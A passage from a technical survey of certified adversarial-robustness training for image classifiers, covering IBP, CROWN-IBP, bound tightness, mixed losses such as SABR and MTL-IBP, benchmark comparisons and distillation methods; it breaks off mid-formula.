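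The networks that Xu and colleagues trained with fusion also had lower verified error than those they trained with IBP alone. The error fell from 69.56% to 66.62% for the seven-layer network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and from 85.15% to 84.14% for the best Tiny ImageNet network at ε = 1/255. The improvement probably comes from the linear relaxation, which fusion makes practical to compute. CROWN-IBP without fusion had already reached 66.94% on CIFAR-10 with a different network, so the looser fused bound seems to have done little harm. On ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels, with 1,000 classes and ε = 1/255, fusion gave a verified error of 91.27%, compared with the 93.87% that Gowal and colleagues reported for IBP.

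## Training with the IBP loss

Training on the IBP loss usually fails if it starts from random weights at the full radius ε. The boxes are then so large that the loss depends mostly on the size of the weights and hardly at all on the images. Common remedies are to start with small boxes, tighter bounds or specially scaled weights. Training then makes the network's interval bounds much tighter, but its accuracy on unaltered images suffers. Training on bounds tighter than IBP's often gives worse networks, for reasons researchers only partly understand.

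### Why training fails at the full radius

Suppose a hidden layer has n inputs whose intervals all have length δ, and its weights are Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation ω. The average absolute weight is ω·√(2/π), so the pre-activation intervals have an average length of n·ω·√(2/π)·δ. If positive and negative pre-activations are equally likely, the ReLU halves this average. Each layer therefore multiplies the length of the intervals by about

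g = n·ω / √(2π).

A common choice for ReLU networks is ω = √(2/n), which keeps ordinary activations at about the same size from layer to layer. But the intervals still grow by a factor of √(n/π) per layer, which is 5.6 for 100 inputs and 12.6 for 500. After five layers with 100 inputs each, they are about 5,700 times longer.

Each IBP bound is the value of d_i at the centre of the last hidden box minus a radius. If the centre values are around 1 and the radii are in the thousands, two very different images have almost the same loss. The gradient then mainly shrinks the weights. This lowers the loss quickly, but training can end with a network that ignores its input and returns equal logits.

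Gowal and colleagues saw training fail in this way on MNIST at ε = 0.4. Without a gradual increase in ε, none of their networks exceeded 11.35% accuracy. The MNIST test set contains 1,135 ones among its 10,000 images, so a network that always predicts "one" has exactly this accuracy. The best of the failed networks had probably become constant classifiers of this kind.

### Raising ε and lowering κ

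At ε = 0 the IBP loss equals the clean loss, so training can begin as usual and then enlarge the boxes slowly enough for the weights to adapt. Gowal and colleagues keep ε at 0 for a warm-up period and then raise it linearly to its final value ε_train. Over the same steps as this increase, they lower κ, the weight of the clean loss, from 1 to either 0 or 0.5, whichever gives the better result.

```
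for each training step t:
    s = (t − warmup) / rampup, limited to the range 0 to 1
    ε = s · ε_train
    κ = 1 − s · (1 − κ_final)

    d_IBP = IBP bounds for the batch at radius ε
    loss = κ · cross_entropy(logits, y)
           + (1 − κ) · cross_entropy(−d_IBP, y)

    update the weights using the gradient of loss
```

The increase takes up a large part of training on harder datasets:

| Dataset | Warm-up | Increase in ε | Total steps |
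|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,000 | 10,000 | 60,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 |
| Reduced ImageNet | 10,000 | 100,000 | 200,000 |

For CIFAR-10, these 100,000 steps used batches of 1,600 images, or 3,200 passes through the training set. A shorter run of 350 passes with batches of 50 gave a verified error of 71.70% at ε = 8/255, compared with 67.96% for the best network.

The final training radius can also be larger than the test radius. Gowal and colleagues found that training at a larger radius improved generalisation. Their best MNIST network for ε = 0.1 was trained at 0.2, and their best for ε = 0.3 was trained at 0.4. On CIFAR-10 they used a training radius 10% above the test radius.

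### CROWN-IBP

A schedule keeps the boxes small at first, but the bounds are still loose for their size. CROWN-IBP starts with tighter bounds and replaces them with IBP's as training proceeds. For each logit difference, it uses the mixture

(1 − β)·(IBP bound) + β·(linear relaxation bound)

in the cross-entropy. Both bounds are sound, so the mixture is too for any β between 0 and 1.

In the small network, the linear relaxation gives bounds of 1 and 0.25, and IBP gives 0.5 and −0.5. With β = 0.5, the mixed bounds are 0.75 and −0.125, and the loss is 0.958. This is between the loss of 0.764 from the linear relaxation alone and the loss of 1.180 from IBP alone.

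In most experiments in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, β falls from 1 to 0 while ε rises, so the last stage of training uses IBP bounds alone, and each step then takes no more computation than ordinary IBP. The linear relaxation's bounds are much higher than IBP's early in training, but on average the two are almost equal by the time ε reaches its final value.

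The next table shows CIFAR-10 results at ε = 8/255 for the largest of the three architectures that Gowal and colleagues used. Each cell gives the error on unaltered images, then the verified error.

| κ at start and end | IBP | CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 59.41%, 71.22% | 54.02%, 66.94% |
| 1 and 0.5 | 49.01%, 72.68% | 45.47%, 69.55% |
| 1 and 0 | 58.43%, 70.81% | 55.27%, 67.76% |

CROWN-IBP lowers both errors in every row. A final κ of 0.5 gives a clearly lower error on unaltered images than a final κ of 0, but a higher verified error. The starting value of κ matters less.

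On MNIST at ε = 0.4, the best verified error falls from 14.80% to 12.06%. Part of this improvement comes from a longer schedule, which helped CROWN-IBP but made IBP one to two percentage points worse. With the shorter schedule that worked better for IBP, CROWN-IBP reached 12.84%.

CROWN-IBP also makes training more reliable. The same paper compares the methods on 18 small and medium architectures for MNIST and 17 for CIFAR-10, increasing ε over schedules of different lengths. Without a clean loss, IBP did not converge reliably on all of these architectures when ε rose quickly. CROWN-IBP performed better than IBP at every schedule length. This supports the idea that loose early bounds cause much of the instability.

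### Initial weights, batch normalisation and regularisers

The growth of the boxes can also be tackled directly. Setting the growth factor g to 1 gives

ω = √(2π) / n.

For n = 100 this is 0.025, compared with 0.141 for the common choice. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* uses this idea to set its initial weights so that the average box length stays constant from layer to layer. This initialization leaves τ unchanged, but because the loss depends on the absolute size of the radii, training no longer starts with a loss in the thousands.

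The smaller weights also weaken the signal. With ω = √(2π)/n, each layer multiplies the typical size of the activations by √(π/n), or about 0.18 for n = 100. After five layers, the part of the logits that depends on the image is several thousand times smaller than with the usual weights.

The paper therefore makes two further changes. One is to add batch normalisation to every layer, mainly to balance the numbers of active and inactive ReLUs. IBP training can upset this balance by turning units off, which shrinks the boxes but leaves fewer units to carry information about the image. Batch normalisation subtracts the average pre-activation, which makes it harder for a unit to be inactive on every image.

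Batch normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the pre-activations, which is proportional to the size of the weights, so rescaling a layer's weights changes neither its normalised outputs nor their intervals. If the learned factor γ is 1, the growth factor returns to about √(n/π), whatever the value of ω. In a network with batch normalisation, the initial weights alone therefore cannot stop the boxes from growing.

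The third change is to add extra terms to the loss, called regularisers, while ε is rising. One penalises boxes that grow too much between the input and the hidden layers, and another penalises an imbalance between active and inactive ReLUs. With all three changes, ε can reach its final value in far fewer steps.

### How the network adapts to its bounds

The small network shows how training can tighten its own bounds. A gradient step on the IBP loss lowers the weight on x1 in h2. Suppose this weight falls from 1 to 0.5, so that

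h2 = ReLU(0.5·x1 − x2).

The interval for h2 shrinks from [0, 1.5] to [0, 0.75], and the IBP bound on d_2 rises from −0.5 to 0.25. The bound on d_1 stays at 0.5, so both bounds are now positive and IBP certifies the network. The IBP loss falls from 1.180 to 0.869, while the clean loss stays at 0.306 because the two logit differences at x swap values. For d_2, τ rises from 0.57 to 0.82.

The exact minimum of d_2 also rises, from 0.5 to 0.75, but by much less than the IBP bound. Most of the gain in the IBP bound therefore comes from the bound becoming tighter, not from the network becoming more robust.

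#### Comparison with an exact solver

The same adaptation occurs in large networks. Gowal and colleagues checked their IBP-trained networks with both IBP and a mixed-integer programming solver. They also attacked the networks with PGD. SVHN is a dataset of house-number photographs.

| Dataset and ε | Error under attack | Verified error, solver | Verified error, IBP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 2.11% | 2.23% | 2.92% |
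| MNIST, 0.2 | 3.90% | 4.48% | 4.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 6.12% | 8.05% | 8.21% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 10.34% | 14.88% | 15.01% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 32.46% | 37.60% | 39.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% |

On CIFAR-10, the solver certifies 0.48 percentage points more images than IBP does at ε = 8/255, and 5.90 points more at ε = 2/255. Training with a smaller radius puts a smaller penalty on the widths of the intervals, so it does less to make the bounds tight.

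The solver had a time limit, and images it could not settle count as errors. The true worst-case error therefore lies between the attack column and the solver column.

For the CIFAR-10 result at 8/255, Gowal and colleagues also added a loss on PGD examples to reach a verified error of 68.44%, according to *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, which cites direct communication with them. Without that loss, the verified error was 73.52% with IBP and 72.91% with the solver. The gap is still small, at 0.61 points, so the conclusion about tightness also holds when training uses only the IBP loss.

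#### Tightness after training

Mao and colleagues measured the change in τ directly, using local tightness. They trained the same four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with IBP and with PGD examples:

| Training and ε | Tightness τ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 2/255 | 0.001 | 81.2% | – |
| IBP, 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| PGD, 8/255 | 0.007 | 69.3% | – |
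| IBP, 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |

A τ of 0.001 means the IBP box is about 1,000 times wider than necessary. After IBP training at 8/255, the box is about 2% too wide. PGD training also makes networks more robust, but it doesn't optimize for tight interval bounds.

Mao and colleagues varied ε from 0.00001 to 0.05 in a smaller convolutional network. As ε increased, τ rose to 0.98 with IBP training but hardly changed with PGD training.

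### A theorem about rising tightness

Mao and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, IBP training pushes τ up in a deep linear network. Let

W* = |W_L ⋯ W_1| and W† = |W_L| ⋯ |W_1|

be the matrices that give the exact and the IBP output radius. Let R(ε) be the average cross-entropy computed on the IBP output box. The theorem assumes that

- every input coordinate lies between −1 and 1,
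- every entry of W† is positive, and a single number τ > 0 satisfies W* = τ·W† and varies smoothly with the weights,
- for some c below 1 and all i and j, ‖∇W*_ij‖/W*_ij ≤ c·‖∇W†_ij‖/W†_ij, where the gradients are taken over all weights, and
- 2Mc(1 + c) ≤ 1 − c, where M is the largest row sum of W*.

Then, for every ε,

⟨∇(R(ε) − R(0)), ∇τ⟩ ≤ 0.

The difference R(ε) − R(0) is the additional loss caused by the box. The inequality implies that, to first order, a small gradient step to reduce this additional loss does not reduce τ. It does not imply that τ approaches 1. It also does not apply to the whole IBP loss R(ε), because reducing R(0) may also reduce τ.

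The conditions are hard to meet, partly because τ differs from one output to another in a real network. The last two conditions also require each exact path sum to change much more slowly, relative to its size, than the corresponding IBP sum. Any c up to 1/(1 + 4M) is small enough for the last condition, but this limit is only 0.024 for M = 10.

The condition on the gradients cannot hold in a two-layer linear network whose weights are all trained separately. In such a network, both gradients consist of the same weights, apart from signs, so they have the same length. Since W*_ij is never larger than W†_ij, the inequality would hold only if c were at least 1. The theorem can therefore apply only to deeper networks, and the measurements are stronger evidence than the theorem that IBP training raises τ in practice.

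### The cost in accuracy

Tight bounds restrict what a network can compute, because they limit how it can combine positive and negative weights. In the comparison at ε = 2/255, clean accuracy is also much lower after IBP training (63.0%) than after PGD training (81.2%). At 8/255 the gap grows from 18.2 to 27.1 percentage points.

This loss may not all come from tightness, because the two methods' networks also differ in robustness. High tightness is not always necessary for high certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues cite results for COLT, which combines adversarial training with a tighter relaxation and uses no IBP bounds. At 2/255, COLT reached a τ of only 0.009, yet its certified accuracy was 60.7% and its clean accuracy 78.4%, both well above IBP's. At 8/255, IBP certified more images, 31.0% against 26.7%, although COLT still had higher clean accuracy. So IBP's restriction seems to help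 mainly at larger radii.

On downscaled ImageNet images, Gowal and colleagues found a clean error of 84.04% after IBP training at ε = 1/255, compared with 48.84% after standard training and 51.52% after PGD training. PGD training also gave a lower error under attack than IBP training, 70.03% against 90.88%. But the IBP-trained network was the only one they could prove robust on any of the images.

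### Width and depth

A larger network can compensate for some of the restriction, but width helps more than depth. Mao and colleagues trained convolutional networks with 3 to 13 layers on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255. They measured the share of training images that IBP certified, which shows how well a network can fit its data despite the restriction. This share peaked at seven layers and then fell, while τ dropped quickly up to seven layers and then rose again.

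This rise suggests why extra depth stops helping. The bounds of a network with random weights loosen exponentially with depth, so training has to tighten them more in a deep network before IBP can certify anything. This tightening uses up the capacity that the extra layers add.

Mao and colleagues then varied the width of the seven-layer CNN7 from half to sixteen times the standard. The share of certified training images rose with every increase, though by less and less, and τ fell gradually. On test images the gains from width were small:

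| Dataset and ε | Width | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1× to 4× | 98.83% to 98.86% | 98.10% to 98.23% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1× to 4× | 97.44% to 97.66% | 93.26% to 93.35% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 1× to 2× | 67.93% to 68.06% | 55.85% to 56.18% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1× to 2× | 47.35% to 47.83% | 34.17% to 33.98% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 1× to 2× | 25.33% to 25.40% | 19.46% to 19.92% |

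Mao and colleagues state that greater width improves certified accuracy in all settings, but with plain IBP training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, certified accuracy fell by 0.19 points. They note that the gains from width are comparable to several years of progress in training methods.

Width matters partly because compressing an image and then reconstructing it can enlarge the box around it, as a theorem shows. Suppose images with d pixels all lie in a k-dimensional linear subspace. A layer with only k units can then encode each image so that the next layer recovers it exactly. The box around the image grows, however, because it also extends in directions outside the subspace. For a random subspace and large d, the exact output range has a radius of about √(2k/π) times the original, while IBP multiplies the radius by about 2k/π. With k = 100, these factors are about 8 and 64. A layer with d units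 can copy its input and leave the box unchanged.

The main convergence result for IBP training also depends on width. In *On the Convergence of Certified Robust Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2022), Yihan Wang and colleagues prove that gradient descent on the IBP loss from random weights reaches zero certified error on the training data with high probability. The convergence is linear, meaning the loss shrinks by at least a constant factor per step. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks with the logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, and requires a large enough width and a small enough ε.

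When ε is small, the boxes at the start are small, so the theorem does not cover the case where training fails without a schedule. It also applies only to the training data and gives no guarantee of certified accuracy on new images.

### Why tighter relaxations often train worse

Bounds tighter than IBP's are often no better for training, even though IBP gives some of the loosest bounds for a network with standard training. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) trained one MNIST architecture with several relaxations and measured the share of test images that each could certify at ε = 0.3.

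They also scored the tightness of each relaxation on a network with standard training. The score is the area under the curve of the share of images certified at each ε, so a higher score means tighter bounds. This measure differs from τ.

| Relaxation | Tightness score | Certified after training |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | 86.8% |
| hBox | 1.76 | 83.7% |
| CROWN-IBP, with β = 1 throughout | 2.15 | 75.4% |
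| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | 69.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | 70.2% |

The hBox relaxation treats unstable ReLUs as IBP does but keeps exact linear formulas through all other steps. It is strictly tighter than IBP, so for any fixed weights it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The best possible network for hBox is therefore at least as good as the best for IBP. Jovanović and colleagues prove that this holds whenever one relaxation is strictly tighter than another. Since training with hBox still gave a worse result, gradient descent must have found worse weights.

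Training with tighter relaxations seems to give worse results than IBP mainly at larger radii. On CIFAR-10 at the small radius ε = 2/255, CROWN-IBP with β = 1 throughout had a verified error of 46.03%, compared with 55.19% for the best IBP run.

#### Earlier explanations

*Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* suggests that training on linear relaxations restricts the weights too much. A four-layer MNIST network was trained while ε rose from 0 to 0.3 over 60 epochs. With the method of Wong and colleagues, the norm of the second layer's weights did not grow, and at around ε = 0.2 it began to fall slightly and the verified error began to climb. With CROWN-IBP, the norm kept growing and the verified error did not rise much.

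The paper also conjectures that IBP is easier to optimise because its computation is an ordinary ReLU network. This network has the same depth as the original and takes two images as input, x − ε and x + ε. It outputs the lower bounds, and training it in the usual way makes the original network robust. The computation for a linear relaxation is more complicated and may contain non-differentiable steps. The optimiser may then tighten the bounds in the simplest way, by shrinking the weights.

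#### Continuity and sensitivity

Jovanović and colleagues look for the cause in how the loss changes with the weights. They show that the loss can jump for CROWN, hBox and CROWN-IBP with β = 1. In CROWN, it jumps because the lower line for an unstable ReLU switches between h ≥ 0 and h ≥ p when the two ends of the input interval are equally far from 0.

A network with one neuron makes this visible. Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, use

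y = ReLU(x + w) + 1, with x between −1 and 1.

For w between −1 and 1, the ReLU is unstable and the true minimum of y is 1. IBP returns this value. CROWN also returns 1 if w is at most 0, but for positive w it uses the other line and returns w. CROWN's bound therefore drops from 1 to 0 as w increases past 0.

Suppose we train to raise the CROWN bound, starting from w = 0.1. The bound has slope 1 there, so gradient ascent increases w. Decreasing w slightly would raise the bound from 0.1 to 1, but the gradient does not reflect this.

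The slope of Fast-Lin's two parallel lines is u/(u − l), which changes continuously as an unstable ReLU becomes stable, so jumps cannot explain its poor result. Jovanović and colleagues instead point to sensitivity, meaning that small changes in the weights change the loss in a strongly non-linear way. With all other weights fixed, an IBP bound is a piecewise linear function of any single weight. In Fast-Lin, both u and l depend on the weights of earlier layers, so the bounds contain ratios that are then multiplied across layers.

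These two properties fit the results for all five relaxations, but an explanation with two additional factors can fit five cases fairly easily. A stronger test is to change one property while keeping the others fixed. Jovanović and colleagues tried to modify existing relaxations this way and found that improving one property often made another worse.

#### Smoothing the loss

Balauca and colleagues leave the relaxation unchanged and smooth the loss instead. Their method replaces the loss L(θ) at the weights θ with its average over random changes to the weights:

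L_σ(θ) = average of L(θ + σ·z), where z is a vector of independent standard Gaussian numbers.

They prove that, for any loss that does not grow too fast, the smoothed loss is infinitely differentiable and its slope is limited on a bounded set of weights. They also prove that smoothing makes local optima less sharp, so training is less likely to get stuck in a bad one.

In the one-neuron example, smoothing with σ = 0.5 turns the jump into a gradual decline. At w = 0.1 the slope of the CROWN bound changes from 1 to about −0.20. Gradient ascent now lowers w towards the region where the bound is 1.

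The choice of σ affects how smooth the loss is. Balauca and colleagues plotted the loss of a small convolutional network along the direction of the CROWN gradient. The loss remained very uneven with σ = 0.000001 and was almost flat with σ = 0.0005. Setting σ to 0.00005 removed a bad local minimum and left a useful slope.

The average over all random changes to the weights cannot be computed exactly, so Balauca and colleagues use two approximations. PGPE needs only values of the loss at randomly changed weights. RGS also uses gradients and is up to 40 times faster. They use DeepPoly, which gives the same bounds as CROWN. The table compares certified accuracy after training with and without smoothing.

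| Relaxation | Ordinary gradient | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| CROWN (DeepPoly) | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

IBP does best with the ordinary gradient, but with either form of smoothing the order reverses, and tighter relaxations give higher accuracy. Unlike the earlier comparison, this test keeps the relaxations the same and changes only the shape of the loss. The result supports the view that tighter relaxations fail because their losses are hard to optimise.

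The practical gain in this comparison is small, since the best smoothed result is only 0.65 points above ordinary IBP training, and smoothing makes IBP worse. Smoothing also adds evaluations at several sets of weights and does not reduce the computation that CROWN needs for its hidden intervals. Balauca and colleagues report that the advantage grows with depth and that their methods beat the leading ones on the same architecture in many settings.

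## Losses that mix IBP bounds with adversarial examples

The leading recent methods combine IBP with adversarial training to recover some of the accuracy that IBP training alone loses. Since the worst-case loss lies between the adversarial loss and the IBP loss, a mixture of the two can be closer to it than either one. But the mixture may also fall below the worst-case loss, so training no longer minimises a guaranteed upper bound.

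### Four mixed losses

SABR, which Müller and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs IBP on a small box around an attack point instead of on the whole ball. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the size of the box:

```
x_adv  = result of an attack within ε of x
centre = x_adv, with each coordinate moved, if necessary,
         to within (1 − λ)·ε of x
d      = IBP bounds over the box of radius λ·ε around centre
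loss   = cross_entropy(−d, y)
```

The second step keeps the small box inside the original ball, and the box still contains x_adv. When λ = 0 the box shrinks to x_adv, which gives the adversarial loss, and when λ = 1 it is the whole ball, which gives the IBP loss.

*Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations* proposes three simpler mixtures. They all use the ordinary IBP bounds for the full ball and differ only in where they mix:

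```
d_adv = logit differences at x_adv
d_IBP = IBP bounds over the ball of radius ε

L_adv = cross_entropy(−d_adv, y)
L_IBP = cross_entropy(−d_IBP, y)

MTL-IBP: loss = (1 − α)·L_adv + α·L_IBP
CC-IBP:  loss = cross_entropy(−[(1 − α)·d_adv + α·d_IBP], y)
Exp-IBP: loss = L_adv^(1 − α) · L_IBP^α
```

The paper calls a family of losses expressive if it equals the adversarial loss at α = 0 and the IBP loss at α = 1, and rises continuously from one to the other. All four methods satisfy this definition; in SABR, λ serves as α. For every image, some α therefore makes the loss equal to the worst-case loss. That α is unknown and differs from image to image, but training uses one value for all of them.

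In the small network with ε = 0.5, a single gradient step from x gives x_adv = (0.5, 0), where the logit differences are 1 and 0.5. For λ = 0.5, SABR uses the box [0.5, 1] × [0, 0.5]. The hidden intervals are then [0.5, 1.5] for h1 and [0, 1] for h2, and the bounds on the logit differences are 0.5 and 0. The table compares the losses for α = λ = 0.5.

| Loss | d_1 | d_2 | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
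| Adversarial | 1 | 0.5 | 0.680 |
| Exp-IBP | – | – | 0.896 |
| CC-IBP | 0.75 | 0 | 0.905 |
| MTL-IBP | – | – | 0.930 |
| SABR | 0.5 | 0 | 0.958 |
| IBP | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1.180 |

Here the attack finds the true worst input, so the adversarial loss equals the worst-case loss, and mixing in the IBP bound only adds error. Mixing can bring the loss closer to the worst case when the attack fails to find that input.

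For the same α, the CC-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss, because cross-entropy is convex in the logit differences. The Exp-IBP loss never exceeds the MTL-IBP loss either, because a weighted geometric mean is at most the corresponding arithmetic mean.

De Palma shows that CC-IBP gives the same result as shrinking the last hidden box towards the hidden values at x_adv and then applying the merged last layer. In the small network, the box shrinks from [0.5, 2.5] × [0, 1.5] to [0.5, 1.5] × [0.25, 1], and the merged last layer then gives the same lower bounds as before, 0.75 and 0. SABR also shrinks a box, but at the input rather than at the last hidden layer.

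CC-IBP and MTL-IBP can give very different losses when the IBP bounds are poor. Suppose there are two classes, the logit difference under attack is 10, the IBP bound is −10 and α is 0.1. CC-IBP mixes these into a difference of 8 and returns a loss of about 0.0003, so the image has almost no effect on training. MTL-IBP returns a loss of 1.0, so training continues to raise the bound.

Exp-IBP responds to relative changes in the losses. If the adversarial loss is 1, the IBP loss is 1,000 and α = 0.1, MTL-IBP gives a combined loss of 100.9 and Exp-IBP gives 2.0. The difference matters in deep networks, whose IBP loss can be very large at the start of training. De Palma and colleagues trained PreActResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 with a short schedule and without a gradual increase in ε. IBP could certify almost none of the images after MTL-IBP training, but nearly 20%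 after Exp-IBP training.

IBP-R and TAPS use IBP bounds in other ways. IBP-R attacks the network over a larger region than the one to be certified, and adds a penalty on the area of the ReLU relaxations that a verifier will later use. TAPS propagates a box through the first part of the network with IBP, then attacks the remaining layers from within that box. STAPS, a variant of TAPS, starts from SABR's small box.

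### What a mixed loss no longer proves

Unlike an IBP loss, a mixed loss below log 2 does not prove that the network is robust at x. If the attack on the small network failed and returned x itself, where the loss is 0.306, MTL-IBP with α = 0.1 would give 0.394, well below the worst-case loss of 0.680. SABR has the same weakness, because its small box may contain none of the inputs that the network misclassifies.

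Like the mixture of clean loss and IBP loss, MTL-IBP keeps a small part of the guarantee. A mixed loss below α·log 2 still proves robustness, but for α = 0.01 this threshold is only 0.007.

After training, a separate sound verifier that covers the whole ball has to provide the proof, and it has to be much stronger than for networks trained with IBP alone. Kaulen and colleagues retrained networks with published settings for CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 and verified them with CROWN alone. CROWN certified 53.21% of the test images for the IBP network and 46.29% for the SABR network. The order reverses with a complete verifier. The original SABR publication reports 62.84% for the SABR settings, while the IBP settings had given 52.85%.

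Certified accuracy depends on computing time as well as on training. Kaulen and colleagues needed 1,585 hours to verify their selected SABR networks for this benchmark, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Lowering the limit to 100 seconds cut the total to 227 hours and did not change the comparison between methods.

### The gain in accuracy and its likely cause

Mao and colleagues report the following accuracies for CNN7 at its standard width, certified with a complete verifier:

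| Dataset and ε | IBP, clean | IBP, certified | SABR, clean | SABR, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.44% | 93.26% | 98.82% | 93.38% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.93% | 55.85% | 79.24% | 62.84% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47.35% | 34.17% | 50.78% | 34.12% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 25.33% | 19.46% | 28.63% | 21.21% |

On CIFAR-10 at the smaller radius, SABR improves on IBP by 11.31 percentage points in clean accuracy and 6.99 points in certified accuracy. IBP-R comes close to SABR, with 78.43% clean accuracy and 60.87% certified accuracy. At 8/255, SABR still improves clean accuracy by 3.43 points but certifies no more images than IBP.

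The mixed losses also tighten the interval bounds less than pure IBP training does. Mao and colleagues compared τ on the four-layer network they had used in their earlier measurements. The accuracies for IBP-R come from its original publication.

| Method and ε | Tightness τ | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP, 2/255 | 0.803 | 63.0% | 51.3% |
| SABR, 2/255 | 0.182 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
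| IBP-R, 2/255 | 0.033 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| IBP, 8/255 | 0.977 | 42.2% | 31.0% |
| SABR, 8/255 | 0.950 | 48.2% | 31.2% |
| IBP-R, 8/255 | 0.124 | 51.4% | 27.9% |

At 2/255, the methods with looser interval bounds do better on both measures. At 8/255, IBP-R still has the highest clean accuracy but certifies the fewest images. A complete verifier can probably make up for loose interval bounds when the ball is small, but not when it is large.

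For SABR, τ depends mainly on the radius λε of the box that training propagates, and much less on ε. When Mao and colleagues lowered λ on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, clean and certified accuracy both rose until λ reached 0.4, where τ fell below 0.5. At smaller λ, clean accuracy can keep rising, but the network becomes harder to certify.

These results suggest that mixed losses work more because they control how strongly training restricts the weights than because they closely approximate the worst-case loss. In the experiments of *Expressive Losses for Verified Robustness via Convex Combinations*, better approximations did not necessarily give better results for SABR, CC-IBP or MTL-IBP. The best α also depends on the verifier, with a less precise verifier needing a larger α.

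### Comparing whole trade-off curves

Each method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy by changing α, λ or κ, so a comparison of one network per method depends on which networks the researchers chose. Researchers also put different amounts of effort into tuning. To address this, the CTBENCH benchmark implemented the methods in one library and tuned each with a grid search of up to 250 settings. Most methods then certified more images than originally reported. But CTBENCH still selected one network per method, often favouring certified accuracy at the expense of clean accuracy.

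Kaulen and colleagues instead look for each method's Pareto front. A network is on the front if no other network found for that method is at least as good on both measures and better on one. They tried 300 settings for each method and benchmark, using verifiers that need little compute to guide the search and a complete verifier for the final selection. The table compares the CTBENCH results for CNN7 with those of comparable networks from these fronts. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

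| Dataset and ε | Method | CTBENCH | Pareto search, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | IBP | 67.49%, 55.99% | 69.18%, 55.99% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 67.60%, 57.11% | 76.33%, 60.94% |
| | SABR | 77.86%, 63.61% | 80.15%, 64.44% |
| | MTL-IBP | 78.82%, 64.41% | 79.87%, 64.54% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | IBP | 48.51%, 35.28% | 50.98%, 35.35% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 48.25%, 32.59% | 52.47%, 34.41% |
| | SABR | 52.71%, 35.34% | 56.06%, 34.26% |
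| | MTL-IBP | 54.28%, 35.41% | 54.18%, 35.27% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 26.77%, 19.82% | 32.12%, 21.60% |
| | CROWN-IBP | 28.44%, 22.14% | 30.82%, 22.20% |
| | SABR | 30.58%, 20.96% | 42.10%, 27.42% |
| | MTL-IBP | 35.97%, 27.73% | 39.75%, 30.67% |

Part of the progress since CROWN-IBP came from better tuning of the newer methods. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, MTL-IBP's lead over CROWN-IBP shrinks from 7.30 to 3.60 points of certified accuracy, and from 11.22 to 3.54 points of clean accuracy. But tuning does not explain all of the newer methods' advantage at small radii. MTL-IBP's certified accuracy is still 8.55 points higher than plain IBP's on this benchmark, and its lead over both older methods grows on Tiny ImageNet.

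At 8/255, little of the claimed progress in certified accuracy remains. Plain IBP certifies 35.35% and MTL-IBP 35.27%, a difference too small to rank them. Kaulen and colleagues find that, at this radius, all four methods contribute to the combined front and performance has stalled. IBP and MTL-IBP are also nearly equal on MNIST at ε = 0.3, certifying 94.00% and 93.73% respectively.

At the small radii, SABR tends to give the highest clean accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CC-IBP performs about as well as MTL-IBP, and Exp-IBP performs slightly worse.

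The older methods improved mainly because the search put more weight on the clean loss. Later implementations had dropped the gradual shift from clean loss to IBP loss, which κ controls. Restoring this shift, with a longer warm-up and slower increases in ε, gave IBP and CROWN-IBP better trade-offs.

All these accuracies probably overestimate accuracy on new images, because researchers in this field commonly tune their settings on the test set. Kaulen and colleagues followed this practice to keep their results comparable, then repeated the CIFAR-10 search with a separate validation set. At 2/255, every front from the second search was strictly worse than its counterpart from the first.

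### Learning from adversarially trained teachers

Two methods from 2026 add knowledge distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to imitate another, the teacher. The teacher, which has the same architecture and trains only on PGD examples, is accurate but almost impossible to certify. De Palma could certify a teacher on 1.2% of the first 500 CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255, and its student on 64.4%.

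De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the two networks at the last hidden layer:

1. Shrink the student's last hidden box towards its values at x_adv, as in CC-IBP.
2. For each hidden unit, take the end of the shrunken interval that lies farther from the teacher's value at x, and square the distance.
3. Add up these squares, multiply by 5 divided by the number of hidden units, and add the result to the CC-IBP loss.

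AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, compares output probabilities instead. It replaces the adversarial loss in MTL-IBP with

Σ over i of t_i · log(t_i / s_i),

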